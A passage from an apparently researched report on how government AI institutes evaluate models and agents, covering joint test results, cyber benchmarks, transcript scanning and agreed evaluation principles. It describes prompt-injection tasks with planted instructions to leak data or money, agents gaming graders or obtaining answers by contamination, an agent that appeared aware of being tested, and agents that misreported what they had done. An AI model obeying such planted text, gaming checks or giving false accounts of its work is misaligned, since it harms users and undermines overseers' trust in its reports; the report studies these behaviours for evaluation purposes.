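- A user makes a harmless request, but a file or web page that the agent reads contains a planted instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passes if the planted instruction fails.
- A user makes a harmless request that is vague or carries a hidden risk, such as posting a list of messages of which one contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves out the password or asks what to do.

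Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average and Model B about 23%, with ranges across languages of 33% to 57% and 14% to 35%. The best results in the earlier exercise on conversations had reached about 99%. Seah and colleagues think the drop may point to greater safety problems in agents, but they warn that the two exercises used different models and topics.

The scoring rules are another reason for caution. In the third situation, an agent that could not operate its tools failed the task, just like one that leaked a password. This happened in about 30% of harmless tasks in English, so a low pass rate can reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. With planted instructions, incompetence raises the pass rate instead, because an agent too weak to carry out the instruction passes. The Canadian team saw this in Farsi, where both models resisted planted instructions better than in English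 but also failed to execute tool calls much more often. The team expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. France concluded that evaluators should report a separate pass rate for each situation.

The models passed about 40% of tasks in English, slightly more than in other languages, but this difference did not hold for every model or type of task. With 156 tasks and one run, a pass rate of 46% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points either way. Translation added some noise, since the teams had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the requests. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent could not find that person, however capable it was. Some simulated tools also behaved differently from the real ones. For example, a simulated search tool for the code-hosting site GitHub did not accept GitHub's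 usual search terms, which the agents kept trying to use.

Two other models served as LLM judges. People then annotated the same transcripts without the judges' verdicts on their sheets, which corrected a flaw in the previous exercise. The annotators disagreed with one judge on pass or fail in 15% to 36% of tasks, and with the other in 23% to 41%. The highest disagreement rate in the conversational test had been 18.9%. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In others, an agent started on a harmful request and stopped to ask a question. The annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some judges passed it because it had not finished.

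A few agents also appeared to recognise that they were being tested. One generated a false identity, filled in an official application with it, and then advised the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. It may have complied because it believed the scenario wasn't real, so the transcript is weak evidence of whether it would help an actual fraudster.

### Changing one setting at a time

UK AISI led the cybersecurity strand, which examined how much an agent's score depends on the test's settings. The UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 professional-level tasks and on the 79 easier tasks of Intercode, another set of hacking exercises. In the baseline setup, the temperature was 0.7 and the agent had a command line, a Python tool, ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the words and parts of words that a model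 reads and writes). The teams then changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Intercode score fell by about 39% | Little effect |
| Token limit from 2.5 to 5 million | Almost no extra successes | Almost no extra successes (Intercode only) |
| Two more structured prompts, Intercode | From 67.5% to 62.0% and 62.8% | From 56.5% to 55.6% and 50.8% |
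| Command line or Python tool removed | Lower score, especially without the command line | Slightly lower score |

A statistical model that grouped tasks within each benchmark found no significant effect from the prompts or the loss of a single tool. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the prompt comparison, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode tasks but only 10.5% of Cybench tasks. When the teams removed one tool, the agents usually did the same work with the other but used far more tokens. Without Python, Model F's token use on Intercode rose 120-fold.

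The list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both identify Model F as the model whose accuracy fell at high temperatures, but the detailed results identify Model E. The detailed results are more credible because the statistical model and the raw success rates agree. They also include a plausible explanation. Model F could choose only among the 64 most likely next tokens, which limits how erratic a high temperature can make it, while Model E had no such restriction. The advice to try several settings on a few tasks before the full test is the same whichever model it was. South Korea separately ran Model A on the fraud and leakage tasks at eleven temperatures between 0 and 1 and found no significant difference in safety.

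The uncertainty in the success rates shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The repeated attempts were still informative, because many tasks had mixed results: Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model E did so on 39. For such tasks, the average success rate and the chance of at least one success are very different numbers. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

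$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If an agent succeeds in 20% of runs, an attacker who can run it ten times has an 89% chance of at least one success.

### How scores rise with the token budget

To find out how much budget the agents needed, the teams did not rerun the test at every limit. They took the finished attempts and calculated the success rate under a smaller limit L as

$$S(L)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,\mathbf{1}[t_i\le L]$$

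where N is the number of attempts, yᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and tᵢ is the number of tokens it used. An attempt counts only if it succeeded within the limit. The method is cheap, but it assumes that an agent with less budget would have taken the same steps, and it cannot predict anything above the largest limit that the teams tried.

Both models' curves flattened before one million tokens. On Intercode, Model F had already passed 50% at 125,000 tokens. Doubling the token limit barely helped Model E on Cybench, even though it had hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts.

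Later models use large budgets much better. Inference scaling is the rise in performance with the computing effort spent while a model works, rather than during its training. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, UK AISI argues that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do. On UK AISI's own cyber tasks, success rose steadily with the budget. The agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some needed up to 50 million. The newest models still gained above 100 million. The effect also appears on software tasks, where The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a rise of about 25% between one and ten million tokens.

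A limit of 2.5 million, which was ample for Models E and F, would have hidden those late successes. A claim that an agent cannot do something therefore depends on the limit used in the test. A fixed limit is still useful for comparing models on the same terms. UK AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million when it estimates a cyber "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, success rates without the limit are so high that the institute could not calculate a horizon. Scores under the limit are suitable for tracking a trend, but they understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

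### Faults that the score had hidden

The transcripts showed that Models E and F failed in different ways. In 55% of Model E's attempts, it wrote nearly the same reasoning twice in a row, often repeating a plan that had just failed. This happened in under 4% of Model F's attempts. Model F instead gave up in about 40% of its failed runs. More tokens would not fix either problem, though a better scaffold might interrupt the repetition.

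Other failures had little to do with the agents. Both models failed Intercode's task 7 on all ten attempts. The agent tried to download a file, but the test machine could not find the address. The testers could open the same file in an ordinary browser. In task 79, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Someone who saw only the scores could have concluded that the models lacked the skill for these tasks.

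A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. Seah and colleagues note that the tasks were still solvable in other ways, so a better agent might have succeeded. But the faults could change the ranking. If the Intercode scores were 67.5% for Model E and 56.5% for Model F, as in the prompt comparison, and every affected attempt would have succeeded on a working machine, Model E would rise to about 72% and Model F to about 74%, reversing their order. That assumption is extreme, and keyword searches raise false alarms, but the calculation shows that the 11-point gap is less reliable than it looks.

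The faults may also have made some tasks look harder than they were. A language model scanned the Intercode transcripts and flagged failed internet connections in almost all of the roughly 40 tasks that the agents usually failed, but in very few of the others.

### How to search thousands of transcripts

Nobody can read every transcript of a test with hundreds of long attempts. UK AISI, CAISI and other evaluators therefore wrote a joint paper on the use of language models as "scanners", which search transcripts for a particular kind of event. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes the paper's process as running from the preparation of the logs to the design and validation of a scanner, in a loop. CAISI contributed several of its own practices, which it explains in more detail in CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Put in order,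 they are:

1. Prepare the logs. Add facts that a scanner cannot easily infer, such as whether the attempt succeeded and what the intended solution was.
2. Write a rubric for each benchmark, with concrete examples of what the scanner should flag and what it should not.
3. Start with a scanner that flags too much. People check what it flags, with message numbers to guide them, and keep their decisions as labels for later versions.
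4. Run several scanner models on the same transcripts. Where they disagree, the rubric is probably unclear, so rewrite it and repeat the check.
5. Run the finished scanner on all the logs, combine the scanners' verdicts, and have people confirm the important cases.

Intercode's task 79 shows how this kind of review can change a result. The agent receives a failing score. A scanner that looks for faults in the environment would flag the message that "encrypt.txt" does not exist. A reviewer would then compare the instructions with the list of files, find that the file has another name, and read the rest of the attempt to see whether the agent recovered. If the wrong name caused the failure, the attempt is not evidence about the agent's skill, so the reviewer would remove it from the score, correct the instructions and run the task again.

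As with the Japanese judge in the previous exercise, checking only the transcripts a scanner flags doesn't show which ones it missed. To estimate how many it missed, people also have to read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag.

### Success without solving the task

Transcripts can also show that a pass was undeserved. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, reported on a search through the centre's past agent tests for cheating, which they define as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the test implements it. They distinguish two types. In solution contamination, the agent obtains information during the test that gives away the answer, so this can affect even a model that never saw the benchmark in training. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the automatic grader without doing the intended task.

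For CAISI, the validity of a measurement depends only on what the evaluator intended, not on whether the model knew it was breaking a rule. A benchmark with loopholes is also unfair to models that do the task as intended, because their scores fall relative to those of models that use the loopholes.

Agents succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of logs on Cybench and 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on known software vulnerabilities. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, they succeeded through solution contamination in 0.1% of logs and through grader gaming in 0.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because people confirmed each case but the scanner may have missed others. According to CAISI, unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common.

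Averaging over many models can make grader gaming look like a smaller problem than it is. On SWE-bench Verified, only one of the five models gamed the grader successfully, on 5 of the 498 tasks. This inflated its score by one percentage point, enough to change the order of two closely matched models.

CAISI recommends two ways to correct a score for cheating. If cheating is rare, evaluators can find the affected attempts and discard them. If it is common, the scoring system should detect it and count those attempts as failures. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 attempts, and 5 of the passes are illegitimate. Discarding those 5 leaves 45 out of 95, or 47.4%, while counting them as failures gives 45 out of 100, or 45%. Discarding assumes that the agent would otherwise have done about as well as it did on the other attempts, which is too generous if agents mainly cheat on tasks they cannot solve.

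Prevention is better than either correction. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in cyber tests it limits internet use to installing software packages and visiting approved sites. But overly strict limits can leave an agent without a file it needs, as in Intercode's task 7.

### The same tasks in Singapore and Korea

Singapore and South Korea followed up the third joint test with one of their own. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. In one of the 12 tasks, an agent has to send a meeting summary to everyone who attended, but the notes mention that the agent's company may sue some of the attendees. Other tasks covered refunds, technical support, flight bookings and public help pages.

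Each institute wrote six tasks and built its own test system, and both ran all 12 tasks. They agreed on the main features of the scaffold and on 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria for each task, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data safely. Both ran the same three agents ten times per task and used the same additional model to play the user and judge the transcripts.

The agents met between 74% and 94% of the correctness criteria and between 80% and 100% of the safety criteria, depending on the model, the set of tasks and the institute. Yet only 15% to 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, because a run had to meet every criterion to count. Some agents did a task correctly but still failed on safety. In a task about a late delivery, an insistent customer asked for confidential details of the supplier. In Singapore's runs of this task, two of the three agents met every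 correctness criterion every time but had a safety failure in every run.

The results for the six Singaporean tasks show how far two careful teams can still differ:

| Agent | Correctness criteria met (Singapore / Korea) | Fully correct runs (Singapore / Korea) | Fully correct and safe runs (Singapore / Korea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80.0% / 82.5% | 38.3% / 41.7% | 16.7% / 15.0% |
| Model B | 91.3% / 85.6% | 58.3% / 35.0% | 58.3% / 35.0% |
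| Model C | 80.0% / 82.2% | 50.0% / 43.3% | 23.3% / 26.7% |

Model B had the most fully correct runs in Singapore and the fewest in Korea. The institutes deliberately left their systems different, so it is unclear which difference caused the gap. Scores also depend on which runs are counted. On the Korean tasks, Singapore excluded runs that reached its step limit. Model C was fully correct in 34 of the 52 remaining runs, or 65%, but counting the eight excluded runs as failures would lower that to 57%.

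Some transcripts showed that the agent had misreported what happened. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about internal warnings on the account, told the customer about them, and then recorded that it had not. Another agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that never appeared, and entered the unconfirmed flights in a calendar. A judge that read only the closing messages could have passed both agents. The simulated user also caused problems, once inventing a confirmation number for a booking that the agent could not verify.

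Human reviewers checked a tenth of the transcripts. They agreed with the judge on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's, far more often than in the third joint test. Baek and colleagues attribute this to narrow, factual criteria, such as whether an email contained a password. But the reviewers and the judge agreed on every criterion in only 91.7% of Singapore's transcripts, and a single disputed criterion can change the verdict on a run. In one dispute, an agent had to summarise reports without revealing secrets, but it read only their titles. The judge called this safe. The human reviewer marked the criterion as not applicable, because the agent had never seen the secrets and so had not shown that it could keep them.

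### Partial credit, and judging the path

Evaluators have not settled how much credit an unfinished or flawed run deserves. In Korea's runs of the Singaporean tasks, Model B met the largest share of correctness criteria but had the fewest fully correct runs. Partial credit shows progress on tasks that no agent can yet finish, where a strict score would be zero for every agent. It can mislead on safety, because an agent that protects nine secrets and leaks the tenth has still caused a leak. But a strict score depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task, because a run has more chances to fail if it must meet 15 criteria instead of 5. Singapore and Korea published both kinds of score, so readers can at least see when the two conflict.

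Evaluators also have no settled rule on whether to judge an agent by the outcome or by the path it took. Seah and colleagues consider the two equally important, and CAISI wants evaluators to ask how an agent solved a task, not only whether it did. But what an agent writes about its plans can differ from what it does. In the third joint test, one agent began to comply with a request for a phishing email, then recognised the danger and warned the user instead. This run was safe if judged by its outcome, but a rule that fails any partial compliance might count it as unsafe. Baek and colleagues base their verdict on what the agent actually sent, regardless of what it wrote about its intentions.

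There is a case for counting any method that works when testing for dangerous abilities, because a real attacker does not care whether a break-in used the weakness the test's designers had in mind. CAISI accepts that full internet access may be the most realistic way to measure the upper limit of a model's ability. But if the claim is about skill at one kind of attack, success by another method is not evidence of that skill, so the evaluator has to say beforehand which methods are allowed. CAISI found that its own rules had been unclear. On CVE-Bench, it had forbidden agents to look up further details of a vulnerability, although it thought it reasonable for them to download and study the software's source code, as human researchers often do.

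## December 2025 to February 2026: eight agreed principles and five open questions

The Network's members had learned from three joint exercises many ways a test can go wrong, but their six aims of 2024 gave little guidance on running one. In the first week of December 2025 they met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, to discuss what makes an evaluation good. CAISI hosted the meeting, which people from industry and other technical organisations also attended. On 13 February 2026, shortly before the India AI Impact Summit, the Network published the results as a list of agreed practices and open questions. The full text is in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, and the American account is in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

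### A new name without "safety"

In San Diego the members also confirmed that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK took on the new role of Network Coordinator, which UK AISI said it would use to turn the discussions into more detailed written guidance during 2026. Neither announcement gives the coordinator any power over the other members.

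The official explanation for the new name, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, is that the Network's priorities had evolved and that measurement had to keep pace with the technology. The government also linked measurement to public trust, and trust to the adoption of AI by businesses. The news service MLex emphasized the removal of "safety" in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), and its *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* presented the change as the latest of several. The UK's institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, and the US AI Safety Institute had become CAISI. When NIST later renamed its AI consortium, FedScoop described a "trend away from safety" there too.

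CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* offers a milder reading, in which the members moved from a narrow focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous ways of assessing both capabilities and risks. NIST, a US government agency, has a different emphasis. It does not mention the old name, and says CAISI takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

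The February text gives some support to the view that more than the name changed. The word "safety" appears there only in the old name. The eight principles of 2026 omit the 2024 aims of proportionate safeguards, involvement of the people affected and repeated assessment after release. Whether evaluators should use a risk model at all is now an open question. But some of the difference comes from the subject, because the 2024 statement was about assessing risk and the 2026 one is about running evaluations. UK AISI also kept testing models for dangerous cyber abilities under its own programme. The members seem to have narrowed their joint work, but this is not evidence that they individually stopped working on safety.

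### What the eight principles require

The first principle is that evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they build or run a test, and should state this in their report. An evaluator would breach it by making 20 comparisons between two models and then writing the report around the one significant result. Even if the models were equally good, the chance of at least one "significant" result in 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Readers can't tell from a stated purpose whether the evaluator chose it beforehand, but a dated public plan would show this. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, provides a protocol for writing such a plan. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the protocol as a checklist that also serves as the project's documentation. The Network asks only for a stated objective,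 which is less than UK AISI's own preregistration of 2024.

Under the second principle, transparency and reproducibility, evaluators should report their methods, choices and reasons so that others can replicate the result. If they use a result to support a claim about the real world, they should explain the justification and the uncertainty. Publishing a score without naming the harness, the code that runs a model on a benchmark and grades its answers, would breach this principle. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that differences of as much as 20 percentage points are not uncommon between scores on nominally the same evaluation. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, found conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and traced them to different harnesses.

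Breaches of this kind are easy to find. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed for reproduction was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the developers' records contained none of these settings and the outside evaluators' contained 16.6%. The records come largely from a community repository, so some settings may have been lost in collection rather than omitted from the original reports. Repeating a test is a stronger check than reading about it, but it rarely happens. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold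 about half the time.

The third principle is that test settings should give realistic estimates of performance, which may mean the best a model can do or what it does in ordinary use, depending on the objective. If a developer tries only one plain prompt with a small token budget, the result reflects ordinary use and cannot support a claim that a skilled attacker would get no help from the model, because that claim is about the best the model can do. Outsiders can check the settings if the developer publishes them, but they cannot fully check whether the elicitation was good enough. If someone later finds a much better prompt, the first effort was too weak, but failing to find one does not prove that the effort was sufficient.

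Quality assurance, the fourth principle, applies even when resources are limited, and the members give transcript analysis as an example. An evaluator would breach it by publishing an agent's success rate when nobody had looked at the failures. This could easily have happened with the Intercode task whose file could not be downloaded. Readers need the logs to confirm a report's claim that people reviewed the transcripts. The members set no minimum amount of review, although the amount matters. If reviewers read 30 transcripts chosen at random and find no fault, up to about 10% of all transcripts could still be faulty (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Reviewers would need to read about 300 without finding a fault to lower that limit to 1%.

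Fifth, evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, including the elicitation they used for it. Suppose a model refuses 384 of 400 harmful requests (96%) but resists only 16 of 40 instructions planted in files (40%). An evaluator could report a pass rate of 91% by pooling the items, or 68% by averaging the two percentages. A company that wants the model to read its email could not tell from either number that the model resists so few planted instructions. This principle is the easiest to check because readers need only the report, unless the evaluator ran another test and left it out.

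The sixth principle, by contrast, is that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings, and a single number is easier to understand than ten separate descriptions. The members say the report can still include technical detail. A summary would fail this principle if it gave "pass@10 of 0.89" as its main finding without explaining that an attacker with ten attempts would usually succeed. Evaluators could test a summary by asking several officials to read it and say what they think it means. The members do not propose such a test, so for now the evaluator decides whether the text is clear.

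Evaluators should also strengthen validity. UK AISI calls uncertainty estimates "critical" for statistical validity, and for external validity it suggests realistic scaffolds and cost limits that match real use. Reporting that one model beat another by 87 to 83 on 100 questions, without an uncertainty interval, would clearly breach this principle. Readers can see whether an interval is given, and can recalculate it if they have the results for each question. External validity is much harder to check because that takes evidence of how the model performs outside the test. Even narrow error bars and a realistic scaffold do not ensure construct validity, which means that the test measures the intended ability. The members do not mention construct validity, though Reuel and colleagues single it out as a key challenge.

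The last principle, which draws on the Network's own exercises, is that evaluators should consider how well a system works across languages and cultures. Safeguards may work differently in different places, and checking this "may require" tests in several languages. A company that tests a chatbot's refusals only in English and then presents it as safe for customers in Korea would go against this principle. Readers can see which languages an evaluator used, but they need people who know those languages to check whether the translated prompts still test the same thing. The members do not say how many languages or speakers are enough.

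### Five questions without an agreed answer

Discussions between the members and the AI industry also produced a list of open questions. UK AISI's headings for them are:

1. "Should evaluations use 'risk models'?"
2. "What should evaluators prioritise?"
3. "What information should be shared, and what should not?"
4. "How flexible should report templates be?"
5. "How should evaluators test AI systems (not just models)?"

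More research could answer parts of these questions. Other parts depend on what each organisation is for, or on what it stands to lose.

The disagreement over risk models is largely about mandates. Those in favour argued that a risk model ties a test to a concrete scenario rather than just an abstract ability. Attendees replied that evaluations do not always measure risk, as when testers run a model on a public benchmark. Both points are correct. An institute that warns its government about cyberattacks needs a risk model, while an agency that helps industry write voluntary standards can often do without one. CAISI has both jobs, since US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged it in June 2025 with producing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry with standards. The disagreement is also about whether tests built from a risk model predict harm better than general benchmarks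 do. To answer that factual question, researchers would need good records of actual misuse to compare with the scores.

Priorities depend partly on facts. If evaluators knew how often automated tests miss a dangerous ability, they could better judge how much expert testing to pay for. But Kenya, which wrote the new fraud tasks for the third joint test, cannot determine by measurement whether fraud deserves more of its testing budget than attacks on infrastructure. In a policy forum in *Science*, which AI Evaluation Digest summarises, experts from the EU AI Office and other institutions proposed a way to decide when a test is proportionate. The first step is to check whether the evaluation is suitable and necessary for its task, and the second is to weigh its burden against its effectiveness. These steps give the debate a structure, but people who value the benefit differently can follow them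 and still choose different tests.

Interests conflict most over disclosure. UK AISI describes a tension between openness about methods and the danger of helping others reproduce a "concerning" ability, and expects less tension with public benchmarks. Researchers could study how much a published attack prompt helps a criminal, or how soon published test items turn up in training data. Whatever they found, a developer would still want to protect commercial secrets, an institute that depends on voluntary access would still have reasons not to upset the developer, and outside readers would still want enough detail to check both. The second principle does not resolve this conflict, because it requires evaluations to be repeatable only "in principle".

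How flexible to make report templates is a less important question. The members thought templates could be useful but could not agree on this because evaluations vary so much. A fixed form makes results easier to compare and gaps easy to see, but it may require a red-teaming group to report the number of answer options when its test has none. Evaluators could test how much flexibility helps by reporting the same work on a strict and a loose form and counting what readers find missing. Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of forms that evaluators fill in by hand, because these take effort, duplicate existing documents and have not been widely used. Their own cards draw on existing records automatically and do not require every field. This takes less effort but cannot supply what nobody recorded, and the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for.

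The members agree that evaluators should test complete systems, but they disagree or are unsure about how. Experiments can settle much of this, for example by comparing an agent's behaviour with simulated tools to its behaviour in the finished product. Access is a separate problem, because the company that runs the product controls its filters, data sources and logs, and an outside evaluator may not get to see them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) records that Singapore has since published its own answers on systems, Canada on disclosure and France on priorities.

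### What "consensus" means here

The February document summarizes what the members agree on. UK AISI describes it as a blog post covering the main points of the San Diego discussions and the members' continuing work, and says the list is not exhaustive. NIST calls it a "preliminary consensus". Neither account reports a vote or a threshold for agreement, or names a member that objected. The principles are not binding.

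The two accounts also differ in scope. NIST's headline limits the consensus to automated evaluations, while UK AISI writes about evaluations in general. Whether the members agreed on quality assurance for other work, such as a human uplift study, therefore depends on which account one follows. NIST adds that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including a draft guide to benchmark testing that it had just released for comment. It also says CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. Ten governments with different aims could all accept the text, but it does not show how strongly any of them supports a given principle or what they left out to reach agreement.

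Other researchers have tried to measure agreement instead of summarising it. Evals-consensus, which AI Evaluation Digest introduced to its readers in February 2026, is a preregistered study that uses the Delphi method. Its participants come from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, and people could volunteer on its website. In a typical Delphi study, participants rate each proposal anonymously, see how the others rated it, and then rate it again. The organisers count a proposal as agreed if enough participants support it, and fixing that threshold in advance prevents them from lowering it later to save a proposal they like.

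An overall percentage can still hide disagreement between professions. Suppose the threshold is 75% and 100 people rate a practice. If 72 of 80 academics and company staff support it but only 8 of 20 government evaluators do, it passes with 80%. A study that draws on several professions therefore has to report each profession's result as well as the total. Volunteers may also care more about evaluation practice than their colleagues do, so strong agreement among them may not extend to the rest of the profession.

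Reuel and colleagues carried out a preregistered literature review and write that experts were already rating its results in a Delphi study on evaluation standards. That study is probably Evals-consensus, since Andrea Loehr, who co-wrote the review, lists that initiative as her affiliation. The reviewers started with 748 papers and kept 52, published between 2020 and 2025. From these they extracted 730 recommendations, warnings and other relevant statements, which they grouped into 32 areas of practice, from defining the construct to planning retests. Two reviewers sorted the statements independently and agreed closely on where they belonged (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was between 0.87 and 0.90 for the main categories), though this doesn't show that the statements are right.

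The 32 areas and the Network's list overlap on objectives, uncertainty, elicitation and reproducibility. Some of the differences are:

| Subject | The Network, February 2026 | Reuel and colleagues' 32 areas |
|---|---|---|
| Risk or threat model | Open question | Included |
| Definition of the construct | Not mentioned | Included |
| Contamination and evaluation awareness | Not mentioned | Included |
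| Rubrics and judges | Not mentioned | Included |
| Languages and cultures | Agreed principle | No area of its own |

The right-hand list contains subjects that the literature recommends or discusses, which experts do not necessarily endorse. A subject's absence from the Network's list does not imply disagreement either. For example, the members had seen in their own tests how badly an LLM judge can fail, and probably none of them would object to a rule that evaluators should check one.

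Much of both lists concerns reporting. Of the 730 statements, 44% concern reporting and transparency, 6% concern robustness and stress testing, and 2% concern the tools that run a test. Reuel and colleagues infer that people in the field see its weaknesses more as failures of disclosure than of practice. Three of the Network's eight principles also deal mainly with what evaluators write down, and a fourth, on objectives, partly does. An evaluator can follow all of these and still run a badly designed test.

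The two lists are also not independent. The 52 papers include documents by UK AISI and the European Commission, which both take part in the Network, so some of the overlap comes from the same people recommending the same things twice. The papers also come from a narrower range of places than the Network's members do. Half originated in the United States, and only one had a corresponding author in the southern hemisphere, in Argentina. This may help explain why the review has no separate area for language and culture, which the Network made a principle after testing models in Kiswahili, Telugu and Korean.

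## January to July 2026: written guidance for automated evaluations

Two documents from 2026 explain how evaluators should put the principles of the Network's members into practice in automated evaluations. One is a draft from NIST, and the other is the Network's own guide for third-party evaluators, which builds on that draft. Both are longer than the members' February text, which did not explain how to apply the principles.

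### The American draft

CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026, two weeks before the Network published its principles. NIST calls the practices preliminary, and adopting them is voluntary. CAISI based them on measurement research and on its own tests of frontier models with American AI organisations. The draft is mainly for technical staff who develop, deploy or independently test AI systems, including agents. It has one part on defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, one on implementing and running the test, and one on analysing and reporting the results.

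NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March and asked, among other things, which practices were established and which were still emerging. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders mostly depend on those that commenters posted themselves. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) drew on its authors' research into how reliably agents work. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), a coalition of civil rights groups praised the draft and hoped to see it strengthened and expanded. According to The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results, so NIST should address certification and acknowledge readers without technical training. That request goes beyond how to run a test, because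 an insurer who sets a premium from a benchmark score needs to know how the score relates to accidents, which even a carefully run benchmark cannot show.

In July 2026 the Network still cited the text as an initial public draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. NIST released a separate draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), for comment in August. It describes a four-stage method for building a custom assessment of an AI system and also covers agents.

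### A guide for outside testers

According to UK AISI, the Network completed its guide in July, when its members met industry and civil society groups in Seoul alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* follows the first two parts of the NIST draft, refers readers to that draft for detail, and adds more on elicitation. It has no counterpart to NIST's part on analysis and reporting. It fills some gaps in the February principles by covering construct validity, contamination, evaluation awareness and LLM judges.

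To illustrate the steps, suppose a group of hospitals wants a model to help its pharmacists check prescriptions and hires a testing firm to compare a cheap model with an expensive one.

### Objective, construct and benchmark

The firm first has to establish why the hospitals want the test, because the purpose affects the later choices. The hospitals need to decide which of the two models to buy, if either. A missed interaction between two drugs can injure a patient, while a needless warning takes up a minute of a pharmacist's time, so the firm should give more weight to missed interactions than to false alarms.

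The next step is to define the construct, which is the ability being tested. "Knowledge of medicines" is too vague to test, so the firm might define the ability as naming every clinically important interaction in a patient's list of medicines and recommending what to do about each. The Network also wants evaluators to state what they leave out, such as children's doses here, and to measure the parts of a compound skill separately. A single score would hide the fact that a model may find interactions well but recommend poor remedies. The firm could also ask practising pharmacists to answer the same questions, as a baseline for interpreting the model's scores.

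The firm then looks for an existing benchmark. Suppose it finds two:

- 2,000 multiple-choice questions from old licensing exams, on which both models score about 97%
- 100 written cases, each with a list of medicines and a grading rubric by hospital pharmacists

For each candidate, the Network advises evaluators to record what the benchmark claims to measure and how well the evidence supports the claim. They should also read some of the items and check the difficulty, variety, number of items, cost and risk of contamination. The firm chooses the 100 cases because they are closer to the work, and accepts a wider margin of error than the exam's, which would be less than one point at 95% confidence. The exam is saturated, its answers have been public for years, and its four-option questions are unlike real patient cases.

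How much wider depends on the difference the firm hopes to detect. The Network recommends a power analysis, which estimates how many items a test needs to find a difference of a given size. When two models answer the same items, a common approximation is

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the true difference in accuracy and d is the share of items that only one of the models gets right. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. If the models differ by 5 points and only one is right on 11% of cases, the firm needs about 340 cases. With 100 cases and d at 15%, it can reliably detect only a difference of about 10 points. The hospitals should hear this before they pay for the test.

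### Scoring must match, but prompts may differ

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test, from choosing items to wording prompts and scoring answers. The Network takes three principles for designing it from the NIST draft: comparability, external validity and cost control. These often conflict. If the firm copies one hospital's working conditions exactly, the score will be more relevant to that hospital, but more expensive to obtain and harder to compare with other results.

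For comparability, the Network treats scoring answers separately from generating them. Scoring must always be comparable, so the same grader should score both models' answers using the same criteria and rubric. Otherwise, a five-point lead might only mean that one model had a more lenient grader. For open-ended questions, the Network allows the firm to change the rubric after seeing some early answers, but the firm must then regrade every answer with the new version.

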